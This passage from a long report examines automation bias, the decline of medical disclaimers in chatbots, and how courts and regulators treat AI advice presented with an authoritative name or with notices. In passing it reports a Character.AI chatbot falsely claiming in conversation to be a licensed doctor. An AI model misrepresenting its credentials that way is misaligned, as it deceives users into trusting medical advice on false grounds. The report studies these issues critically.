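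Qazi and colleagues' nudge for physicians gives an anchor for the model's overall accuracy, then a confidence signal for each case. The case-by-case signal is the part that could lower *r* without lowering *a*, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The trivia players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments could not rely on the model's confidence to drop when it was wrong.

The highlighted words in Bo and colleagues' experiment show how such a signal can fail. Highlighting lowered *r* from 56 to 38 per cent, but *a* also fell from 66 to 52 per cent, though not significantly. If a system were right in 90 of the 100 cases in which users first disagreed with it, highlighting at those rates would stop users from accepting about 2 wrong answers and lead them to reject about 13 more right ones. The highlighting marked words that were hard for the model to predict, and a word can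 be hard to predict because the sentence could be phrased in several ways, even when the fact is not uncertain.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

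When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the wrong ingredient it named 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who faced a delay or an extra step. On the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that was not significant. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of these cases, compared with 27 per cent for people who had the AI with a delay or extra step and 8 per cent for those who saw its suggestion immediately.

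Across all the questions, the delays and extra steps made no significant difference to the share of ingredients that people got right (57 per cent with them and 56 without). They made people much more accurate when the AI was wrong, so they must have made people slightly less accurate when it was right, by about 5 points judging from the averages. That might be a good trade for a child's medicine, where accepting a wrong dose is worse than rejecting a right one.

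A maker might still hesitate to add delays and extra steps, because participants rated the versions that had them as more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more, or most wanted to use it again, also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with the version whose users miss the most errors.

### What chatbots actually tell people

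Chatbots have largely stopped adding medical disclaimers to their answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it included a statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for 2022 models to 12.4 per cent for 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025.

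The first figure is an average for a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rate varied widely by subject. In 2022, the model added a disclaimer to 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3 per cent of those about the safety and interactions of medicines.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. They tested only four 2025 models on images, and one of these, Gemini 2.0 Flash, added disclaimers to between 26 and 69 per cent of its answers, depending on the type of image. The reported fall for written questions does not have this problem.

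A later study seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, mainly because the two studies counted different things. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) examined 908 answers that four models gave to real patients' questions in July 2025, and found that 97 per cent advised the patient to consult a professional, at least if symptoms persisted. Sharma and colleagues did not count such advice as a disclaimer, and Reis did not report separately how many answers admitted the model's own limitations. Together, the results suggest that models now rarely say they are unqualified but nearly always refer people to a professional.

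A referral may be more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the reader something to do. The models also made their referrals more urgent when the patient's problem was more urgent. But a doctor and a psychologist judged that about a third of the questions described problems that were suitable for self-care or could wait. If almost every answer advises seeing a professional, the advice does little to show which patients need to, and it does not indicate whether the rest of the answer is right.

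Both studies sent questions to the models through a programming interface, so their counts exclude notices that a company displays around the answer. A ChatGPT user could see a general warning on every page even if no answer contained a disclaimer.

It is uncertain whether people would act on more disclaimers. Reis cites one study in which disclaimers had little effect on how people perceived AI content, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Disclaimers could also make matters worse. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of warnings in AI, medicine and finance, suggests that some users may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more, while others stop noticing a warning they see every day. Bo and colleagues, whose participants saw a fixed disclaimer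 only four times, also doubt that it would keep its effect over long use.

### How much credit a disclaimer deserves

In the earlier arithmetic for a stricter limit, a clinical name doubled *r*, so a notice would have to halve *r* to cancel that. Neither the general warnings that Vicente and Matute tested nor the disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested would have been enough. The warnings cut *r* by about two fifths in one experiment and a tenth in the other, and the disclaimer cut it by about a fifth on the logic questions.

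If the name raised *r* by only a few points, one of the more effective notices might cancel the rise. But the plain chatbot's maker could add the same notice just as easily, and it would probably lower *r* for that system too. The gap between the two systems could then remain.

A general notice is still worth including, because it costs almost nothing to add and the experiments that measured *a* found no significant loss of right answers from it. But it should not justify a looser limit on errors unless a trial of the product shows that it reduces *r*, regardless of how much weight a court may give it. A specific notice is a better reason to loosen the limit, especially if it tells parents something they could not find out themselves, such as that nobody has tested the assistant on doses for babies. That information would help them apply Lange's test of whether a question lies outside the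 area in which the system has been validated.

None of these experiments varied both an official name and a warning, so the best way to settle the matter would be a trial that did. Parents would use either the hospital's assistant or the plain chatbot, and would see no notice, a general one, or one listing the questions that system often got wrong. Researchers would record whether parents doubted an answer, whether they opened the medicine's leaflet, and which dose they chose, to see at which step a notice failed.

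The researchers could conclude that a notice cancels the effect of the hospital's name only if they showed that parents accept wrong doses about as often from the hospital's assistant with the notice as from the plain chatbot without it. If about half of parents accept a wrong dose, and "about as often" means within 5 percentage points, the trial would need roughly 1,700 parents in each of those two groups, with one wrong answer per parent. Some parents should use the system for several weeks before they see the wrong answer, because a notice that works at first may lose its effect.

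## What courts and liability law make of an authoritative presentation

Judges have to decide how much a name or a notice mattered without waiting for such a trial. Someone harmed by an AI system's false answer can seek compensation by one of three main routes, depending on the harm. Product liability covers injuries from defective products, negligent misstatement covers losses from relying on careless advice, and defamation covers damage to reputation. The system's presentation can affect the result in all three.

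### The safety that people may expect

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 lists what courts must consider, beginning with the product's presentation and characteristics, including its labelling, design and instructions. Courts must also consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. A court could therefore expect more safety from a product presented as a "clinical assistant" than from a plain chatbot, but still hold the chatbot's maker responsible because people foreseeably ask it about medicines.

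The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products*, as adopted in 2024, explains that the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not those of the injured person. A court can find a defect without knowing *r*, but the patient must still prove that the defect caused the injury, which normally means showing that they acted on the answer.

An impressive name can raise what the public is entitled to expect of a product. According to the preamble, warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Under Article 15, makers also cannot exclude their liability by contract. A clear notice could still reduce what the maker pays, because a court may lower the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and the maker could argue that the person was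 at fault for ignoring the notice.

A notice that the system can make mistakes could also weaken the manufacturer's defence. Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which is harder to argue when they have warned of mistakes themselves.

A hospital that puts its logo on another company's assistant may take on the manufacturer's liability. Under the directive, anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it counts as one. According to the preamble, this is because the name gives the impression that its owner helped to make the product or takes responsibility for it. The rule gives patients another party to sue, but it does not reduce the assistant's errors.

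The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must have the necessary national laws in force by 9 December. They may not make the general level of protection stricter or looser. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which also took presentation into account but did not mention software. A chatbot released in November 2026 would start under the old rules, though a substantial update could bring it under the new ones.

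It is uncertain whether a wrong answer counts as a product defect. The new directive covers software, and its preamble specifically mentions AI systems, including those used online. But the preamble also states that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of e-books or media files.

The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old rules in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had published a herbal expert's column advising readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her skin. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, even though it came from an expert.

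A chatbot's maker could compare a wrong dose to the horseradish column. A patient could reply that the newspaper only carried a person's words, whereas the software itself produced the dose and so malfunctioned. The patient's argument is stronger against an app that exists to check medicines, because under Article 7 courts must consider a product's failure to prevent damage when that is its very purpose. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm.

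### The American consumer-expectations test

Many American courts have used a similar test from the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law. Under this test, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what people generally know about it. Advertising can raise those expectations, and a widely known danger can lower them. The European test may protect users better here, because it considers what the public is entitled to expect and not only what people are used to.

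Courts in many states consider whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, either in addition to the consumer-expectations test or instead of it. California limits the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. It is unclear whether a language model qualifies, since people use chatbots every day but have little idea how accurate one should be about drug interactions.

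The 1965 text also let sellers assume that people would read and follow a warning. The experiments on general notices give that assumption little support. In its 1998 revision, the Institute said that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

American courts also have to decide whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind Character.AI to proceed, but only for defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed. A wrong dose would be hard to classify under that distinction, for the same reason as in Europe.

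### Careless advice and claimed skill

The EU directive does not cover purely financial losses, but someone who loses money because of bad advice may have a claim for negligent misstatement. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that people who give careless information can be liable to someone who reasonably relied on their skill. An advertising agency had lost about £17,000 after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The agency lost the case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". Later legislation limits such disclaimers, and a British business cannot use a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

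The care the law requires of a person depends partly on the skill they claim. Someone who claims to be a surgeon must show the skill of an ordinary competent surgeon. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears. The English court required only the care of a reasonable jeweller, reasoning that a customer who wanted a surgeon's precautions should have gone to a surgeon.

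This is close to the claimed-authority view, since the same procedure would have had to meet a higher standard if a surgeon had done it. By analogy, a company that sells a "clinical pharmacist" might have to take the precautions of a competent pharmacist, such as checking each answer against a database of drug interactions. The maker of a general chatbot might only have to be as careful as other responsible chatbot makers. But courts developed the rule for people, and it governs how much care they take, not how many errors they make, so a company that took a pharmacist's precautions could still avoid liability for the remaining errors.

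### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company's name can make it reasonable to rely on a chatbot even when the chatbot has no professional title. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision from British Columbia, Rivers (2024) held the airline responsible for false information from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot in November 2022, after the death of a grandmother. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

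To succeed, Moffatt had to prove that:

- the airline owed a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it had made the statement carelessly
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement
- this had caused a loss.

The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, since customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

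If Moffatt had received the same answer from a chatbot unconnected to the airline, it would have been much harder to hold the airline responsible. However, the decision (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) is a weak precedent. In an email to other private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal found the airline careless even though it had no evidence about how the airline had tested the chatbot or how often the chatbot was wrong.

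Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure gives companies only limited protection. But in its defense the airline pointed to a link to a correct page, not a notice that the chatbot could make mistakes. It also referred to contract terms that might have protected it, but never produced them. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a clear warning beside the answer would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable.

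### Whether a reader would take the answer as fact

Perceived authority can affect whether a statement counts as defamatory. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff.

Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the foundation. Walters argued that users would reasonably take ChatGPT's answers as fact because OpenAI offered it as a research tool, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

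In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The disclaimers were only part of the reason, according to extracts from the order in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and the lawsuit was more recent than the information available to the version he was using. He confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court concluded that a reasonable user in his position would not have believed it without checking.

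The court also rejected the claim because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and had admitted that he suffered no actual damage. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would make mistakes, but the court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", which means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. The court treated OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors as evidence against actual malice.

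According to Eric Goldman's blog, defamation cases of this kind have no future if such disclaimers are enough to defeat them. The ruling does not go that far, because it concerned one well-informed reader who rejected the answer. A hospital patient who has never seen a chatbot make something up is in a different position, even if they see the same notice.

The reasonable-reader test may also protect a chatbot that everyone knows to be unreliable, because nobody should believe it, while making a more accurate one liable for its rare errors. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the Georgia court's assumption to become harder to defend as people trust AI more, whatever the disclaimers. She adds that a similar claim might also fail in England, where claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. That would be difficult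 if the only person who saw the statement did not believe it.

### The suits over Google's AI answers

A regional court in Munich has since rejected the argument that users can check an AI answer for themselves (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. In January 2026, searches for one company's name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps. The publishers argued that the summary confused them with other businesses.

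The summary was labelled "AI overview" and linked to sources, but on 28 May the court treated the text as Google's own content. Google therefore could not use the legal protection for services that pass on other people's material. The court banned Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The Munich court's reasoning depends on how the answer is produced and presented. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's findings that AI Overviews use their own words and contain claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. After the ruling, Google repeated an argument the court had dismissed, that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court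 held Google directly responsible, whereas in the 2013 autocomplete case Google had to act only after someone told it of a problem.

The ruling is an interim injunction, which forbids Google from repeating the statements but does not award damages. The publishers did not have to prove that Google had been careless. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

Google has not yet persuaded a US court to accept the same defence that OpenAI did. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false claims that he had a criminal record and had committed sexual assault. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that he is seeking $15 million. Google responded that most of the claims concerned errors by its earlier chatbot, Bard, and that it had dealt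 with those errors in 2023, but this does not fit the 2025 dates of the 22 statements.

On 24 July 2026 the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that its warnings prevented any reasonable reader from relying on the answers. The judge replied that she could not assess the warnings without knowing their wording, their prominence and who had seen them. The Georgia court had decided *Walters* after the parties gathered evidence, but *Starbuck* had not reached that stage. Delaware law also requires proof only that readers would understand the statement as defamatory, not that they believed it.

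Starbuck also alleges that he warned Google's lawyers before the 22 statements appeared. If he proves this, his case will differ from that of Walters, who had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He relies on Google's AI for the claims that it was deliberately biased against him and had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and language models readily invent such details. Adams accepted these claims only for this ruling, because a Delaware court must assume at this stage that a plaintiff's factual allegations are true if they are at all conceivable.

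A Minnesota case may provide better evidence of whether readers believe AI answers. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes how customers of Wolf River Electric allegedly cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, ruling that Google had tried to move it to federal court too late. If the customers testify that they believed the answer, Google will find it harder to argue that no reasonable reader would have believed it.

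### One wrong answer from two products

Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks an AI system whether she can also take ibuprofen for back pain. She gets the answer that the two are safe together, though the combination increases the risk of serious bleeding. A week later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The same answer could have come from a general chatbot with a notice that it can make mistakes, or from an app sold as a "clinical pharmacist".

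| Route | General chatbot with a notice | "Clinical pharmacist" |
|---|---|---|
| Product defect, under the EU directive | Possible: the question was foreseeable and the notice cannot cure a defect, but the maker may argue that the answer is only information | Stronger: the name raises the safety people may expect, and the app's purpose is to prevent this kind of harm |
| Negligent misstatement | Harder: she must show that she reasonably relied on the answer despite the notice | Stronger: the maker invited reliance and may have to take a pharmacist's care |
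| Defamation | No claim: the answer is not about her | No claim: the answer is not about her |

If the answer also falsely stated that a particular drug company had hidden deaths from its painkiller, the company could sue for defamation. Under the reasoning in *Walters*, the general chatbot's notice would help its maker, while the title "clinical pharmacist" would make it more reasonable for a reader to take the claim as fact. Under the Munich ruling, both makers might be responsible for the text as their own content.

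The name therefore improves the patient's chances in court, but none of these rules sets a stricter error rate in advance. The directive gives no number, so a court would still have to decide how many mistakes the public should expect from a "clinical pharmacist".

Even under the same standard, liability can also be more expensive for the maker of the more trusted product. If the title doubled *r*, as in the earlier arithmetic for a stricter limit, the app's maker would face twice as many possible claims as the chatbot's maker for the same number of errors. That gives the app's maker a greater incentive to reduce errors, without a special rule for authoritative names. The incentive is weaker in practice, because many patients would never connect an injury with an answer they had read a week earlier.

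### Disclaimers in court and in experiments

The court in *Walters* treated repeated warnings as a reason for users to doubt what they read. In the experiments, general warnings had weak and inconsistent effects on whether people accepted wrong answers. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because a court's reasonable reader is partly an ideal, and a judge may think people ought to heed a clear notice even if many do not. But a ruling on that basis makes the user bear the loss and does not make it less likely.

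Whether people heed a warning matters less when a court uses it to judge the company's state of mind. A company that openly warns of errors is less likely to be publishing falsehoods with actual malice, even if nobody reads the warning. The experiments on whether people heed warnings are more relevant when a company argues that its warning made it unreasonable to believe the AI system's answer. They also support the EU's refusal to accept that a warning makes up for a defect in a product.

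The Delaware judge raised questions about the warnings' wording, their prominence and who saw them, which leaves room for such evidence. American courts already accept consumer surveys in false-advertising cases. In a case like Starbuck's, the parties could show people the same false answer with and without Google's notice and measure how many believed it. If the notice made no difference, Google could hardly argue that it kept reasonable readers from taking the answer as fact.

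## How regulators use a maker's claims to decide which rules apply

Courts usually examine a product's presentation after someone has suffered harm. Regulators examine it earlier, because the purpose a maker claims for a product helps determine which rules apply to it. A hospital that advertises its assistant as able to "diagnose" may need clinical evidence and approval from an outside body, while a company that offers the same model to "answer questions" may need neither.

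### From an advertisement to a risk class

European Union law on medical devices covers software only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in the clinical evaluation and in "promotional or sales materials or statements". An advertisement can therefore help make a chatbot a medical device in law, even if the software stays the same.

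*Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), written by representatives of the member states in the Medical Device Coordination Group, explains how makers can decide whether their software is a medical device, though it is not legally binding. Software is a device if it has a medical purpose, does more with data than store, send or simply search it, and does so for the benefit of individual patients. The last condition excludes a library of scientific papers or a generic treatment pathway.

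The regulation sorts devices into four risk classes: I (the lowest), IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers can generally certify class I software themselves. For the higher classes they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices.

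Suppose a company sells one chatbot to parents under two descriptions.

| | "Explains common childhood illnesses" | "Diagnoses your child's illness" |
|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose | Probably none, if the information is general | Yes, because diagnosis is on the legal list |
| Risk class | None | IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong answer could cause |
| Before sale | No approval under device law | Clinical evaluation and a notified body's assessment |
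| Medical claims in advertising | Ordinary consumer law | Must also have clinical evidence behind them |
| EU AI Act | Must tell users that it is an AI | Also counts as high-risk, with further duties from August 2028 |

The word "inform" does not guarantee the lighter treatment. A chatbot that "informs parents of the right dose for their child" falls under Rule 11 because it provides information for a treatment decision. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists software that recommends insulin doses to patients as an example of a device. A maker is safer promising general information, but if a parent types in a child's age, weight and symptoms, a language model will probably give a reply about that child unless the maker restricts it.

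Under the guidance, the risk of harm affects only the class of software that already has a medical purpose, not whether software is a device. A general chatbot would not become a device just because it gave thousands of parents a wrong dose. A higher class does not set a maximum error rate either. The maker has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a notified body checks the evidence, so a maker that makes a bolder claim must prove more. This may also lead to fewer errors, but only if the assessment is good enough to find them.

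### When the claims and the function differ

In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice limited how far advertising can make a product a medical device. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) describes a dispute over blank plastic wristbands on which hospitals print patients' names. In advertising to hospitals, the maker cited statistics on medical errors and claimed that the bands helped staff give the right drug to the right patient. A German trade association argued that these claims made the bands medical devices.

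The court disagreed for two reasons. First, only claims about how people use a product determine its intended purpose, and the maker's claims described identifying patients, which is not a medical use. Second, the product must be objectively capable of a medical function, and a blank wristband is not. So a maker cannot turn an ordinary product into a medical device by talking about patient safety.

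It is less clear whether a maker can keep a medical product outside the regulation by making no medical claims. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) advises that removing medical language from a true device will not take it outside the regulation. But the firm also reads the judgment as requiring both a stated medical purpose and a medical function. A general chatbot that can suggest a dose may have a medical function even though its maker claims no medical purpose. The wristbands in that case had neither, so the court did not have to decide how to treat a product with only the function.

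A chatbot's own claims are also hard to count towards its intended purpose. According to Osborne Clarke, statements count only if they come from the manufacturer and appear in the kinds of material that the regulation lists. The Character.AI chatbot claimed in conversation to be a licensed doctor, so a regulator would have to argue that its answer was the maker's own promotional statement.

Sidley's *Is my product a medical device* recommends assessing AI products one feature at a time. A feature that transcribes consultations is probably administrative, while one that suggests a dose or ranks possible diagnoses is probably a medical device. If regulators took this approach to general chatbots, they could regulate a chatbot's advice on doses without regulating the recipes it gives.

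### Intended use in the United States

The American counterpart of intended purpose is intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It can infer that intent from labels, advertising, other statements and the product's design. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), for example, explains that an activity monitor is not a device unless it is "specifically intended or marketed" for a medical purpose.

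In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians to make decisions. To qualify, a software function must meet four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors
- it displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and published guidelines
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

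Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third criterion. A dosing tool could therefore be exempt if a hospital gives it to doctors but count as a device if the hospital gives it to parents. That distinction makes sense if professionals are better at catching errors, as the health workers in Rajasthan were when the official chatbot misstated guidelines they knew. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules against patient software it considers low-risk.

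FDA writes that software which makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. Taken literally, this would include any chatbot that tells a parent how much medicine to give. But the legal definition depends on intended use, and the maker of a general chatbot will argue that it never intended the chatbot to be used this way. Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). A maker can therefore reduce its obligations by describing a product as a wellness coach, as long as the product stays within that role.

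### Automation bias in the FDA's guidance

The FDA is unusual in making automation bias part of its test for whether software needs regulation. Its definition of the bias includes errors of both commission and omission.

In its 2022 guidance, FDA considered automation bias under the third criterion. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that FDA thought clinicians were more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list of options. Software that gave one specific answer therefore lost the exemption. The law firm Sidley objected in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that FDA had added a limit that Congress had not included in the broad exemption it wrote.

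FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how FDA will decide whether only one option is appropriate. Chatbots often give one confident answer, and if that answer is wrong, the absence of alternatives may make the error harder to notice.

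The agency now considers automation bias and urgency under the fourth criterion, which covers whether a clinician can review the advice. Software for urgent decisions still fails this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease could avoid regulation as a device, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours could not. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also counts as a device. FDA's commissioner presented the revision as cutting unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it keeps many of the existing policies.

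For decisions that are not urgent, FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed it and how well it did in tests. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. The agency's example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases, but FDA still considers it a device because clinicians cannot see which facts influenced a recommendation or whether the training cases resemble their own patients.

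These requirements would help clinicians check the advice, but they do not ensure that clinicians will check it. The physicians in Qazi's trial could consult conventional references but still scored lower when some recommendations were wrong, and most participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never opened a source. A language model can also write a convincing rationale that does not reflect how it produced the answer. FDA accepts that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice. Such a test would be more informative if it included wrong recommendations and counted how many clinicians followed them.

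### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act also determines a system's intended purpose partly from promotional material. Software that is a medical device and needs a notified body's assessment counts as high-risk under the Act, so a claim to "diagnose" can bring a second set of duties. If a hospital changed a general chatbot's purpose so that it became high-risk, the Act would treat the hospital as the system's provider, and the hospital would take on these duties itself.

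Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias. This duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices.

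Even when Article 14 applies, its effect on *r* may be small. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's study, and awareness alone is a weaker measure. The duty also covers only people whom an organisation has assigned to oversee a system, so it would help a nurse who checks the assistant's answers before parents see them, but not a parent at home.

Article 50 also covers general chatbots, whatever their makers claim. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the EU did not postpone this duty. The duty should make it harder for a chatbot to pass as a human doctor, and people rate medical advice more highly when they think it comes from one. But it does little to stop people from relying too much on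 a system they know is a machine, as participants did in Skitka's flight experiment.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The mark identifies content as AI-generated but does not show whether it is true, so it cannot help a parent judge whether a dose is correct.

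### Robot lawyers, doctors and therapists

Some rules apply to a maker's claims regardless of the product's class. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used its general powers against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

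The FTC (2025) finalized its order against DoNotPay in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

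The order is a clear example of matched presentation. DoNotPay may still call its product a robot lawyer if it can prove the comparison, and it may offer the same legal help, with the same errors, under a more modest name. Like California's case against Tesla, the complaint concerned what the company told customers, so the agency did not have to show how many people had acted on bad advice.

California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, applies existing restrictions on health professionals' titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It prohibits terms that falsely imply a licensed person is providing the advice. The law covers the system's functionality as well as its advertising, so it can apply to claims a chatbot makes in conversation. European device law may not cover those claims. A name such as "clinical assistant" is a harder case because it suggests expertise without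 necessarily implying a licence.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that restricts the service as well as the title. Companies may not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and a professional may not leave therapeutic decisions or conversations to the software. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work and some other support. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. But the law exempts public self-help and educational material that does not claim to offer therapy, so the maker's description still matters. A maker may insist that its general chatbot offers only conversation, even when someone confides in it as they would in a therapist.

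Roberts and Gonzalez disagree about whether New York's S7263 regulates only the use of a title or also the work itself. A rule about titles doesn't affect general chatbots, but one that covers the work could prevent them from answering many useful questions.

### The gap for general chatbots

These rules can put the heaviest burden on a product that causes little of the harm. Suppose a hospital's "diagnostic assistant" answers 10,000 questions about doses in a year and gets 1 per cent wrong. If parents accept 60 per cent of the errors, they give 60 wrong doses. A general chatbot with no medical claims answers 5 million such questions and gets 2 per cent wrong. If its users accept 30 per cent of the errors, they give 30,000 wrong doses. The hospital would need a notified body's approval in Europe, while the chatbot's maker might only have to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

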